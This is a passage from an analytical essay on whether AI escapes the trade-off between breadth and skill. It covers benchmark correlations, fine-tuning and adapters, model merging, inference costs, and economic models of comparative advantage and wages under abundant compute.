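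Psychologists have known this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor lay behind the scores. Researchers have since looked for one in AI models, by calculating how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could explain:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a general factor explained 66 percent.
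- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

For people, the usual figure is 40 to 60 percent.

Scores on different tests rise together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, as a model from 2025 is compared with one from 2023. Krakauer adjusted for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The general factor then explained 77 percent of the variance, and all ten correlations between tests were still positive. So among models of about the same age, those that are ahead in one subject also tend to be ahead in the others.

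There may be a trade-off underneath. When Krakauer removed the general factor and looked at what was left, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. This looks like strong evidence of specialization, but most of it is arithmetic. All five tests contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What is left then adds up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. If the five remainders vary equally, with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar r$, then

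$$5\sigma^2 + 20\,\bar r\,\sigma^2 = 0$$

which makes $\bar r$ exactly −0.25. Five columns of random numbers would give about the same result.

The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programming exercises (0.53), while arithmetic and science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). Krakauer interprets this as a real division between reasoning and routine execution. Differences in test difficulty could also explain it. Models improve first on easy tests, where they soon have little room left to improve, and later on hard ones. An older model will then look relatively good at arithmetic and a newer one relatively good at science, even if neither gave up skill at one to gain skill at the other.

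Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second pattern in a larger set of tests and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. chrisg777's summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes it as being good at code and bad at everything else. "Bad" here must mean bad compared with other models of the same general ability, since one dominant dimension accounts for most of the differences in score. The pattern could reflect a trade-off or just what each company chooses to work on.

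### Why the correlations do not settle it

Positive correlations between scores do not show that breadth has no effect on skill, because more compute can hide a trade-off in models as more food does in animals. In the relation-extraction study, most of the nine usable mixed models would have done better on either general or literary text if they had trained for that field alone. Yet one model had the lowest score on both kinds of text and another had the highest on both, so from the scores alone the two skills would seem to improve together.

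The correlations also depend on which models are included. Benchmark tables mostly list general models, because narrow ones cannot do most of the tests. Leitão Filho and colleagues built a model with 37.5 million parameters to analyse how beams bend, and deliberately left it incompetent at everything else. A table that included a few hundred models like that would show much weaker correlations, and perhaps negative ones.

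A general factor among AI models also reveals little about how they compare with people. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* attempts to put models and humans on one scale, but encounters tests that are trivial for people and hard for AI models. The paper calls a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable" and tries four instead. A human specialist could therefore keep an advantage at a task that is easy for people and hard for AI models, even while every model improves at everything.

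### How large the cost is

When size and training were equal, the mixed models of Christou and Tsoumakas had F1 scores about 97 percent as high as the specialists'. In the formula that Egas and colleagues use for species in two habitats, a generalist with 97 percent of a specialist's efficiency corresponds to a trade-off strength of about 0.04. In the tank with two equal nutrients, the generalist won at any value below 1. The trade-off is very mild, though the comparison is inexact because an F1 score is not a feeding rate.

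The gap between mixed models and specialists looks larger when measured by errors. The mixed models' shortfall from a perfect score was 8 percent larger than the specialists' on general text and 12 percent larger on literary text. That hardly matters for a newspaper archive, but customers may pay a good deal to avoid mistakes in work where a single one is very expensive.

Two kinds of text are not much breadth, however, and both fields involved the same basic task. The cost could grow as a model takes on jobs with less in common. Leitão Filho and colleagues conjecture a general limit,

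$$R \cdot C \le f(B)$$

where $R$ is a system's reliability within a field, $C$ is how many fields it covers, and $f(B)$ rises with its computing budget $B$. They have not proved it, and it ignores skills that carry over from one field to another. Even if it holds, a large enough budget removes the difficulty. Reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, so a specialist that is close to that limit has little left to gain, while a generalist with a growing budget can go on adding fields without becoming worse at the ones it has.

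Among the mixed models in the Qwen family, one with six times as many parameters as another scored 5.3 points higher on average, on a scale of 100. At that rate, doubling a model's size would roughly make up for the two points lost to breadth. But the gain was very uneven, and the larger model did slightly worse on general text with two worked examples in the prompt.

Breadth reduces an AI system's skill, but usually not by much. The loss is smallest when jobs share skills or when the system can look up the facts it lacks. It is largest when a job has its own arbitrary conventions and thousands of labelled examples already exist, as in relation extraction, where frontier models that weren't trained on the task trailed the specialists by about 15 points.

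Narrow AI does well under those conditions, but they offer human specialists little protection. The half-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-5.4 began as a small general model, and two days on a graphics card would be enough to make two or three more like it for other jobs. A clerk who sorted documents by hand is no better off being replaced by a small model than by a large one.

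## What copying, fine-tuning and scaling change

The second premise is that people can copy, fine-tune and scale AI until breadth puts it at little or no disadvantage. Each of these operations removes a limit that living things cannot escape, but all of them have drawbacks.

### Copying

A copied AI model starts with every skill of the original, while children inherit their parents' genes but very little of what their parents learned, so every new surgeon has to go through medical school.

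All the copies can therefore share one training bill. If training costs $1 billion and the owner runs 10 million copies, each copy's share is $100. If it costs $200,000 to train a surgeon, 10 million surgeons cost $2 trillion, and the last costs as much as the first. For a model that costs $F$ to train and $c$ to run, each of $n$ copies costs

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

More copies shrink the first term but do nothing to the second.

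Suppose each of the 10 million copies completes 1,000 tasks. Training then adds 10 cents to the cost of a task. To see how that compares with the cost of running a model, take two current prices from a company that tests AI models on an index of nine difficult tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Meta's smallest model at $0.14 per task, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's much stronger one at $26.54. Ten cents would be a large part of the cheap model's price and a negligible part of the expensive one's. (These are prices to customers, so they may already include some of the training cost, along with any profit or subsidy.)

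The number of copies depends partly on how many kinds of work a model can do. If the $1 billion model could only draft contracts, and there was work for 10,000 copies, each copy would have to earn $100,000 to pay for the training. A general model's 10 million copies can be used in a thousand different trades, all of which help pay for the training.

Running a copy takes memory as well as calculation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters takes up 167 gigabytes. Many users can share a single loaded set of weights, so "10 million copies" would mostly mean 10 million requests in progress. But each request needs its own working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid recalculating them.

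The memory a model uses per token varies widely between designs. Going by the figures in Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* for three models of about 30 billion parameters, Meta's Muse Glimmer stores about 53,000 bytes per token, Qwen3.6 about 66,000 and Gemma 4 about 860,000. If the system kept everything, a document of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would take up 5.3 gigabytes with Muse Glimmer and 86 with Gemma 4. An operator with a fixed amount of memory therefore has to choose between a few long documents and many short ones.

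### Fine-tuning

Someone who spends ten years becoming a tax lawyer cannot spend the same years becoming a surgeon. Fine-tuning removes this limit because it can work on a copy of the model. The owner keeps the original and can start from it again for the next job, or for several jobs at once.

The cheapest common method, low-rank adaptation, doesn't even need a complete copy for each specialist. Much of a model consists of large square tables of weights. If $W$ is one of these tables, the method leaves it unchanged and trains two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds a correction:

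$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million weights. If the rank is 16, $B$ has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together, $B$ and $A$ have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, about 0.4 percent as many as $W$. The pair of tables is called an adapter. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more memory and time.

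Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, studied an unnamed company that uses more than a thousand adapters. They estimate that a typical model with 200 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and an adapter about 2 gigabytes. Five hundred full copies would therefore need 100 terabytes, while one model with 500 adapters would need 1.2 terabytes. *S-LoRA* (2023) had already reported a system that could run thousands of adapters from a single machine.

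Demand for these specialists is uneven. For one of the company's models, five adapters received more than 70 percent of the requests in a week, and each of the others received well under 1 percent. A human specialist in such low demand would have to find other work, but an adapter can stay in storage until the next request. AI can therefore fill niches too small to support a person.

Adapters still compete for the machine they share. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 adapter to process a 2,000-token prompt. When the two ran together, the smaller adapter's slowest responses took 84 percent longer to begin, because the software sizes its calculations for the larger one. The team reduced these delays by grouping similar adapters and moving them between machines as demand changed.

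### What a specialist forgets

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it did before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Average scores can hide this loss. A model that learns one president's name and forgets another's gets the same score as before, but it can no longer help someone who asks about the one it forgot.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question, for almost 30 combinations of model and training. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards. Some such changes come from lucky guesses. If a model's accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after it, on questions with $k$ options, the share they expect from guessing is

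$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, that is 2 percent of the questions, which they subtract.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and usually lower in larger models. Some models trained on narrow material, such as those trained heavily on programming, forgot more than models trained on a mixture of subjects. But some of the programming models had retained the knowledge and no longer gave answers in the format the test required. On a multiple-choice question, they might put the answer inside a piece of code, or give a number instead of a letter.

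One might expect adapters to prevent forgetting, since they leave the original weights alone. The evidence is mixed:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small model on several language tasks in turn. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 19.9 points on the earlier tasks and adapters lost 0.6, but the adapters also learned less, with a final accuracy of 59.5 percent against 64.5.
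- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about the same amount of forgetting with both methods.
- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found more forgetting with adapters, which lost 11 and 14 points on a test of following instructions in two versions of the experiment.
- *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) also found larger losses with adapters, on tests of programming.

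A small adapter can change a model a lot, but an operator can detach it and get the original model back exactly. A lawyer's retraining can't be undone this way. Forgetting then matters only when a request reaches the wrong specialist. If a medical adapter makes the model worse at programming, that does no harm as long as programming questions go elsewhere.

A router is a program that chooses which model handles each request. It may choose wrongly, and some requests need two specialties at once. A router also helps only if the operator keeps enough specialists available.

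### When to split a model

An organization that wants many specialists has to decide how much training they should share. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied this choice with a budget that covered both stages. They sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 groups by subject, trained one model on all of them, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on one group. If the shared stage uses $D$ tokens and each specialist then gets $D'$, the total is

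$$D + 16D'$$

A token in the shared stage can help all 16 specialists, whereas a token in the later stage helps only one. A specialized token is therefore worthwhile only if it improves its own subject 16 times as much as a general token does. This is less demanding than it sounds because, with groups of equal size, only about one general token in 16 comes from a given subject. Splitting becomes worthwhile roughly when the other 15 stop improving performance on that subject and start to reduce it.

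A smaller experiment by the same team shows how they can interfere. The team made two imaginary phone books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers, and trained a tiny model to memorize them. When the books were identical, shared training was always best. When they had half their entries or none in common, and the budget was limited, the best approach was to spend 20 to 40 percent of the budget on shared training and then split into separate models. With shared training alone, accuracy fell to about zero, because the two books contained more than one model could memorize. Breadth clearly reduced skill here, because random phone numbers have no pattern that would let learning one entry help with another, so the model has to store each one separately.

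Ordinary texts on different subjects have far more in common, and splitting helped much less. Seto and colleagues compared split and unsplit models given the same total amount of training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they used 340 billion of the 720 billion training tokens for shared training, which left about 24 billion for each specialist. On eight sets of general questions, split models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters did 1.5 to 2 percent better than unsplit models of the same size. The 2.7-billion-parameter specialists also did 0.6 percent better than a single model with 6.7 billion parameters, but the smaller specialists did not outperform it.

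Splitting a model into specialists can reduce the computation needed to run it, but it requires more storage. Only one specialist, with 2.7 billion parameters, works on a given text, but all 16 together have 43 billion. When Seto and colleagues kept only the two specialists that best suited one broad exam, accuracy across the eight sets fell by about 2 to 3 points. Larger models also needed more shared training before splitting helped, which suggests that extra capacity can delay the conflict between subjects.

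### Putting the specialists back together

Routing is unnecessary if one model can absorb what the specialists have learned. The simplest way to do this is merging, which averages the weights of models that came from the same original. Developers increasingly follow merging with distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate others. The student writes an answer, the specialist in that field scores each token, and the student adjusts its weights to agree more closely with the specialist.

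Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, tried this with five specialists made from one model that handles text and images. They merged the specialists in equal parts, then ran 50 rounds of distillation. The scores in the table are out of 100.

| Field | Original model | Specialist in that field | Merged model | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 71.0 |
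| Questions about images | 58.2 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a computer screen | 51.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Understanding physical surroundings | 51.0 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 58.1 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

The final model came within 1.1 points of a team of the best specialist in each field, and beat the specialist in one field.

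The science specialist shows why it is risky to infer trade-offs from specialists alone. It scored only 15.9 at finding items on a screen, compared with the original model's 51.3, but the combined model scored 78.3 on that task and 71.0 in science. At most 1.9 points of the specialist's science score could have depended on giving up other skills. It lost most of those skills because nothing in its training required it to keep them, as with the viruses that never meet their old host.

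Merging works less well when the specialists have moved further from the original model. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists for longer, and merging them then recovered only 24 to 42 percent of their average gain. A fuller method recovered 97 percent, producing a student model of the same size that scored 0.1 points below the specialists on average. It focused training on questions that a specialist could answer and the student could not, and used a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to protect existing skills. A short second round of training then focused on the fields where the student still lagged.

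Merging a specialist with the original model is a less reliable way to recover what the specialist forgot. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Doll and colleagues partly restored their medical models' ability to follow instructions by merging, but the merging introduced the mixed languages and the wordiness.

Developers already combine specialists into models meant for general use. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. The Solar specialists had about 250 billion parameters each, so they could not all fit on the chips at once. The developers kept them in ordinary memory and swapped them in one at a time.

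Five, seven or twelve fields are far fewer than the number of occupations, and the phone books show that a model of fixed size must eventually run out of room. But an owner who reaches that limit can keep some specialists separate or buy a larger model.

### Scaling

An animal can eat more, but its body limits how much it can use. A person is similarly limited to one brain and 24 hours in a day. But a developer with enough money can give a model more parameters, train it on more text, and let it work longer on each problem. This is what ecologists call acquisition, and it is why a competitor with a larger budget can be better at everything.

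A standard formula for a model's error, which Seto and colleagues build on, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in training, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A larger budget can increase both $N$ and $D$ and so reduce the error, but no budget can reduce it below $E$. The gains also become more expensive. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, halving the second term takes about ten times as many parameters.

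The developer still has to divide the compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, times the number of training tokens, $D$, so training 6.7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training 1.3 billion parameters on 720 billion. The larger model will usually be more capable, but the smaller one will need less compute each time somebody uses it. Doubling the budget improves both options, but this trade-off remains.

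Most current models can also be set to reason for more or less time on each request. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) includes results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, at four levels of effort. It scored 24.6 on the index at 9 cents per task, 29.6 at 16 cents, 34.3 at 25 cents and 36.2 at 41 cents. The first 7 cents of extra spending raised the score by five points, while the last 16 cents raised it by less than two.

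The differences between models are much larger. With the figures for its other models from Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, the company's range looks like this beside two from Anthropic, all at their highest effort:

| Model | Score on the index | Cost per task | Tasks for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | 38 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | 140 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 | 420 |
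| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 | 2,400 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | 7,100 |

Muse Ember scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder for about a fiftieth of the price. It matches the larger model on a test of automating office work, at 68.1 percent, so a customer with only that kind of work would gain nothing by paying for Muse Wonder. Its main weakness is factual knowledge. In one test it answered only 21.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 34.7 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5, largely because it declined to answer 64 percent of them. Declining so often also kept its rate of false answers to half of Haiku's. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

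Ember and Haiku have the same overall score, but Ember scores higher on one set of programming tasks (40.9 percent against 32.8) and lower on another (27.2 percent against 34.9). These differences may only reflect what each company chose to work on.

Claude Fable 5.2 also takes longer than comparable models, averaging 44.1 minutes per task against a median of 12.9. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers can get text up to 2.5 times as fast by paying twice the price per token. Energy use is harder to compare because it depends on the chips and the size of the model, but every token a model writes takes some electricity, and Fable wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, nearly four times the median.

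These trade-offs persist even as new models improve in capability, speed and price at once. Fable 5.2 is stronger than the version before it, writes up to 30 percent faster and costs 20 percent less per token. But on any given day, $1,000 buys either 38 tasks from Fable or about 7,100 from Ember.

Customers can get around some of this by using several models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable not noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for many everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for hard, complex or long jobs. Suppose ten tasks in a hundred need Fable and Ember can do the other 90. Sending each task to the right model costs $278, while sending them all to Fable costs $2,654. This saving depends on knowing in advance which ten tasks need Fable. In Meta's announcement, the founder of the coding company Cline describes teams saving money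 in a similar way, by giving Ember parts of a larger job.

### One model and a population of copies

People who say AI escapes trade-offs may mean that a single model has none, or that a population of copies can cover every specialty. A single model clearly has trade-offs. It can run out of room for unrelated facts, it usually trails its own specialists by a point or two, and no single setting makes it both the cheapest and the best.

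The claim about a population is much stronger. Each copy can be a specialist with real weaknesses while the population has someone, so to speak, for every job, much as *Homo sapiens* spread across the world as a generalist species of local specialists. The checklist for the two kinds of demon gives different answers for the two cases:

| Condition | One model for every job | Copies fine-tuned for different jobs |
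|---|---|---|
| A new copy can work, and be copied, at once | Yes | Yes, after someone has trained the first for that job |
| Nothing limits the number of copies | No | No |
| No copy breaks down or goes out of use | No | No, but an identical copy can replace it |
| It does every job as well, for the price, as the best human specialist | No, since a person may use a better specialized model | Plausible for many jobs, unproven for all |
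| The price covers everything it needs | Uncertain | Uncertain, with extra training and routing to pay for |
| It stays ahead when people retrain | Only if its owner keeps improving it | Likely where good training examples exist |
| There is enough compute for all jobs at once | No | No |

Neither is a Darwinian demon in Law's sense. The population comes closer to a Hutchinsonian demon, but fine-tuning can add a specialty only if somebody has suitable examples, or at least a way to tell good work from bad.

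Human workers taken together also cover every existing specialty, but the AI population can change more quickly and cheaply. If demand moves from bookkeeping to translation, a bookkeeper may need years to retrain, whereas an operator who already has both adapters can switch the same chips to translation almost at once. The trade-offs inside each model do little to protect the bookkeeper, because her employer can choose from the whole AI population. That population is still limited by the supply of chips, which all the copies have to share.

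## Comparative advantage and the wage that limited compute would leave

The limited supply of chips is the basis of the best-known economic argument that people would keep working even if AI became better at every job. The argument applies comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it produces more than others from the same input. It has a comparative advantage if its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative it gives up, is lower than theirs. A person, country or machine with an absolute advantage in everything cannot also have a comparative advantage in everything, because the better it is at one task, the more it gives up by spending time on another.

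### The fast typist's secretary

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do every task better than any person, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary's job depends on the investor's limited time, which Smith calls a producer-specific constraint. Compute could be such a constraint for AI, because chip time used for one task can't be used for another, while human brains and muscles use no chips. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same argument, with time as the limit on people and compute as the limit on AI.

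Suppose some amount of compute can produce either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, and an appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. Using the compute for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value than using it for engineering. An engineering firm would therefore outbid the patient for the compute, and she would see the human doctor even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

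Smith thinks such work could pay well, because AI would make customers rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, few people would hesitate to spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

Real jobs are harder to divide up than this, because their steps depend on each other. Suppose a person can write the summary of a report in 5 minutes but needs 8 minutes to get a usable one from an AI model. Leaving the summary to the AI can still save her time if it also does the steps before and after, because she can let it run straight through and check only the finished report. To write the summary herself, she would have to stop and check the figures first, which might take another 6 minutes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that however large a person's advantage at one step, there are some neighbouring steps that make it more efficient to leave that step to AI. People may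 therefore lose tasks in which they have a comparative advantage if those tasks fall between steps that AI does.

### The price of an AI-hour

Comparative advantage determines who does a task, but the pay depends on the price of compute. Suppose that in an hour, one copy of an AI model can produce 100 units of research or 10 units of care, and a person can produce 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it produces, while a person gives up only 1, so people have the comparative advantage in care.

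If there are 200 AI-hours and patients need 1,000 units of care, the AI can provide all the care in 100 hours and produce 10,000 units of research in the other 100. If people provide 500 hours of care, they free 50 AI-hours, and research rises to 15,000 units. If they spent those 500 hours on research instead, they would add only 500 units.

However, an hour of human care saves only a tenth of an AI-hour, and no employer will pay more for it than that tenth costs. At $10 per AI-hour, a carer's wage cannot exceed $1. At $1,000 per AI-hour, it cannot exceed $100. If a person produces $h$ units in an hour, the AI produces $m$, and an AI-hour costs $p$, the wage $w$ satisfies

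$$w \le \frac{h}{m}\,p$$

Carers earn this maximum as long as AI also does some of the care, because an employer would have to replace each hour of a carer's work with a tenth of an AI-hour. If there are enough people to provide all the care that patients want, carers compete with each other and the wage can fall as low as a hundredth of the price of an AI-hour, which is what a person could earn by doing research.

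*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar link between whole firms. In one special case of its model, all-human and all-AI firms both stay in business, and the ratio of the wage to the price of a machine equals the ratio of output per worker to output per machine.

Copying pushes down the price of an AI-hour, because a developer can load the same skills onto every chip it has. If an AI-hour sells for $1,000 and costs $2 in chips and electricity, developers will move chips to this work from anything less profitable. The price will fall to $2 unless they run out of chips to move first, in which case it will stay higher. At $2, a carer can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

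If customers want much more research than the chips can supply, they bid up the price of an AI-hour. A rise from $10 to $1,000 lifts the limit on a carer's wage from $1 to $100, even though carers are no better at their work than before.

Chip rents both rose and fell during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the rent of Nvidia's H100 chip rose 40 percent as Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief from December, reported that the rent of the newer B200 rose 28 percent between May and November for immediate rental but only 14 percent for two-year contracts, perhaps because renters expected the shortage to ease. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

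Higher rents do not necessarily help human workers, because chips and software also become more productive. If rents rise by 28 percent while the work AI does per chip doubles, the compute needed to replace an hour of care becomes 36 percent cheaper.

Many of Smith's readers objected that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the opportunity cost of using AI for minor jobs keeps rising. This is a good reason to think that the opportunity cost will never be zero, but it doesn't show that the cost will rise. If the number of AI-hours grows tenfold while spending on them only triples, the price per hour falls by 70 percent, and a carer who could earn up to $100 can now earn up to $30. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a forum post,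 argues that compute will hold back the replacement of people only if many extremely valuable tasks need enormous amounts of it. It questions whether most valuable tasks do, and notes that the cost of a given task has fallen rapidly.

### Restrepo's model

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that computers with enough compute will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

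For each kind of work $i$, the amount done is

$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{\alpha_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the human labour and $Q_i$ the compute that the economy puts into it, and $\alpha_i$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. A "human touch" that is hard to imitate makes $\alpha_i$ large but not infinite. An AI therapist might need a vast amount of compute to be as good as a human one, but Restrepo assumes that some amount would do.

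Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

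Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage never required both sides to specialize fully, so AI need not do only research while people do only care. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. AI is in the large country's position. If the amount of compute keeps growing and the number of carers does not, research becomes abundant while care stays scarce. An economy that needs both then has to use some of its compute for care, and AI's costs set the price of human work.

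Once AI does every kind of work, total output is

$$Y = v\left(Q + \sum_s \alpha_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is all the compute in the economy, $v$ is the value of what one unit of it produces, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $\alpha_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task where they save the most. People count as a little extra compute. A worker with skill $s$ earns $v\alpha_s$, the value of the compute she saves, just as the carers earned a tenth of an AI-hour. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than that, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

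### A smaller share of a larger economy

In this model, labour's share of total income tends to zero. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all the workers in an economy, and each unit produces $1 of output a day:

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

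Labour's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent without any worker taking a pay cut. The owners of compute receive all the growth.

The share could become extremely small. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would then make up about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. Restrepo puts the world's current computers at only 10<sup>21</sup>, equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Compute may be less scarce today than this comparison suggests, because software may need far less calculation than a brain performs to do a particular job.

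Wages can rise while labour's share falls. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology raises the output of people and compute alike. If compute grows at a rate $g$, technology grows at $g/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and output grows at $g + g/\beta$. The model's formula for output implies that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and $\beta$ is 2, wages grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent. So Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI keeps rising holds in this version, but not in the basic model, where the price of compute settles at a constant.

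Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, it would produce its old output, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth those workers' current wages. If the old output were greater than the wages, the move would make the economy richer. But in a competitive economy no such gains are left, so the wages must be at least as high as the old output.

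At $10 per AI-hour, the carers earn $1 an hour. Their wage is low in dollars because the things that AI makes are cheap. A unit of care costs $1 and a unit of research costs 10 cents, so an hour's pay buys either one unit of care or ten of research. A carer working alone for an hour could produce only one unit of either.

This result applies to workers as a group, and some of them may lose a great deal. When compute is the bottleneck, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. But when software is the bottleneck, AI takes over each task as soon as it becomes able to do it, and workers take a sudden pay cut when they lose their last remaining task. Smith describes a similar result from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which skilled workers earn a premium for the tasks that AI cannot do and lose it abruptly when AI takes over the last one.

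The other limit is the assumption that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs to production. People in the zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the danger is modest, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

### When people and AI need the same land

In Parliament in 1819, Ricardo dismissed the worry that machines could harm workers, but he had changed his mind by the third edition of his book in 1821, according to Krugman's *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026).

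Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce land and other fixed resources could eventually make wages too low to live on. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $W$ is land, and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

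$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = aA L^{a-1} K^b W^c$$

Since $a$ is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage unless something else increases too. If AI can fully replace people, then running more of it is like adding workers. The table shows what happens to the wage if $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1:

| What changes | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 40% |
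| Ten times the labour and capital | 79% |
| Ten times the labour, capital and land | 100% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital | 50% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital, with technology twice as good | 100% |

The first row shows Barnett's short-term worry that AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. The third row shows constant returns to scale, where increasing every input tenfold also increases output tenfold and leaves the wage unchanged. But investment cannot create much land, so the second and fourth rows, which show decreasing returns to scale, are more realistic over the long run.

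The last row shows that better technology can make up for the shortage of land. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he does not think technology can improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI lowers wages.

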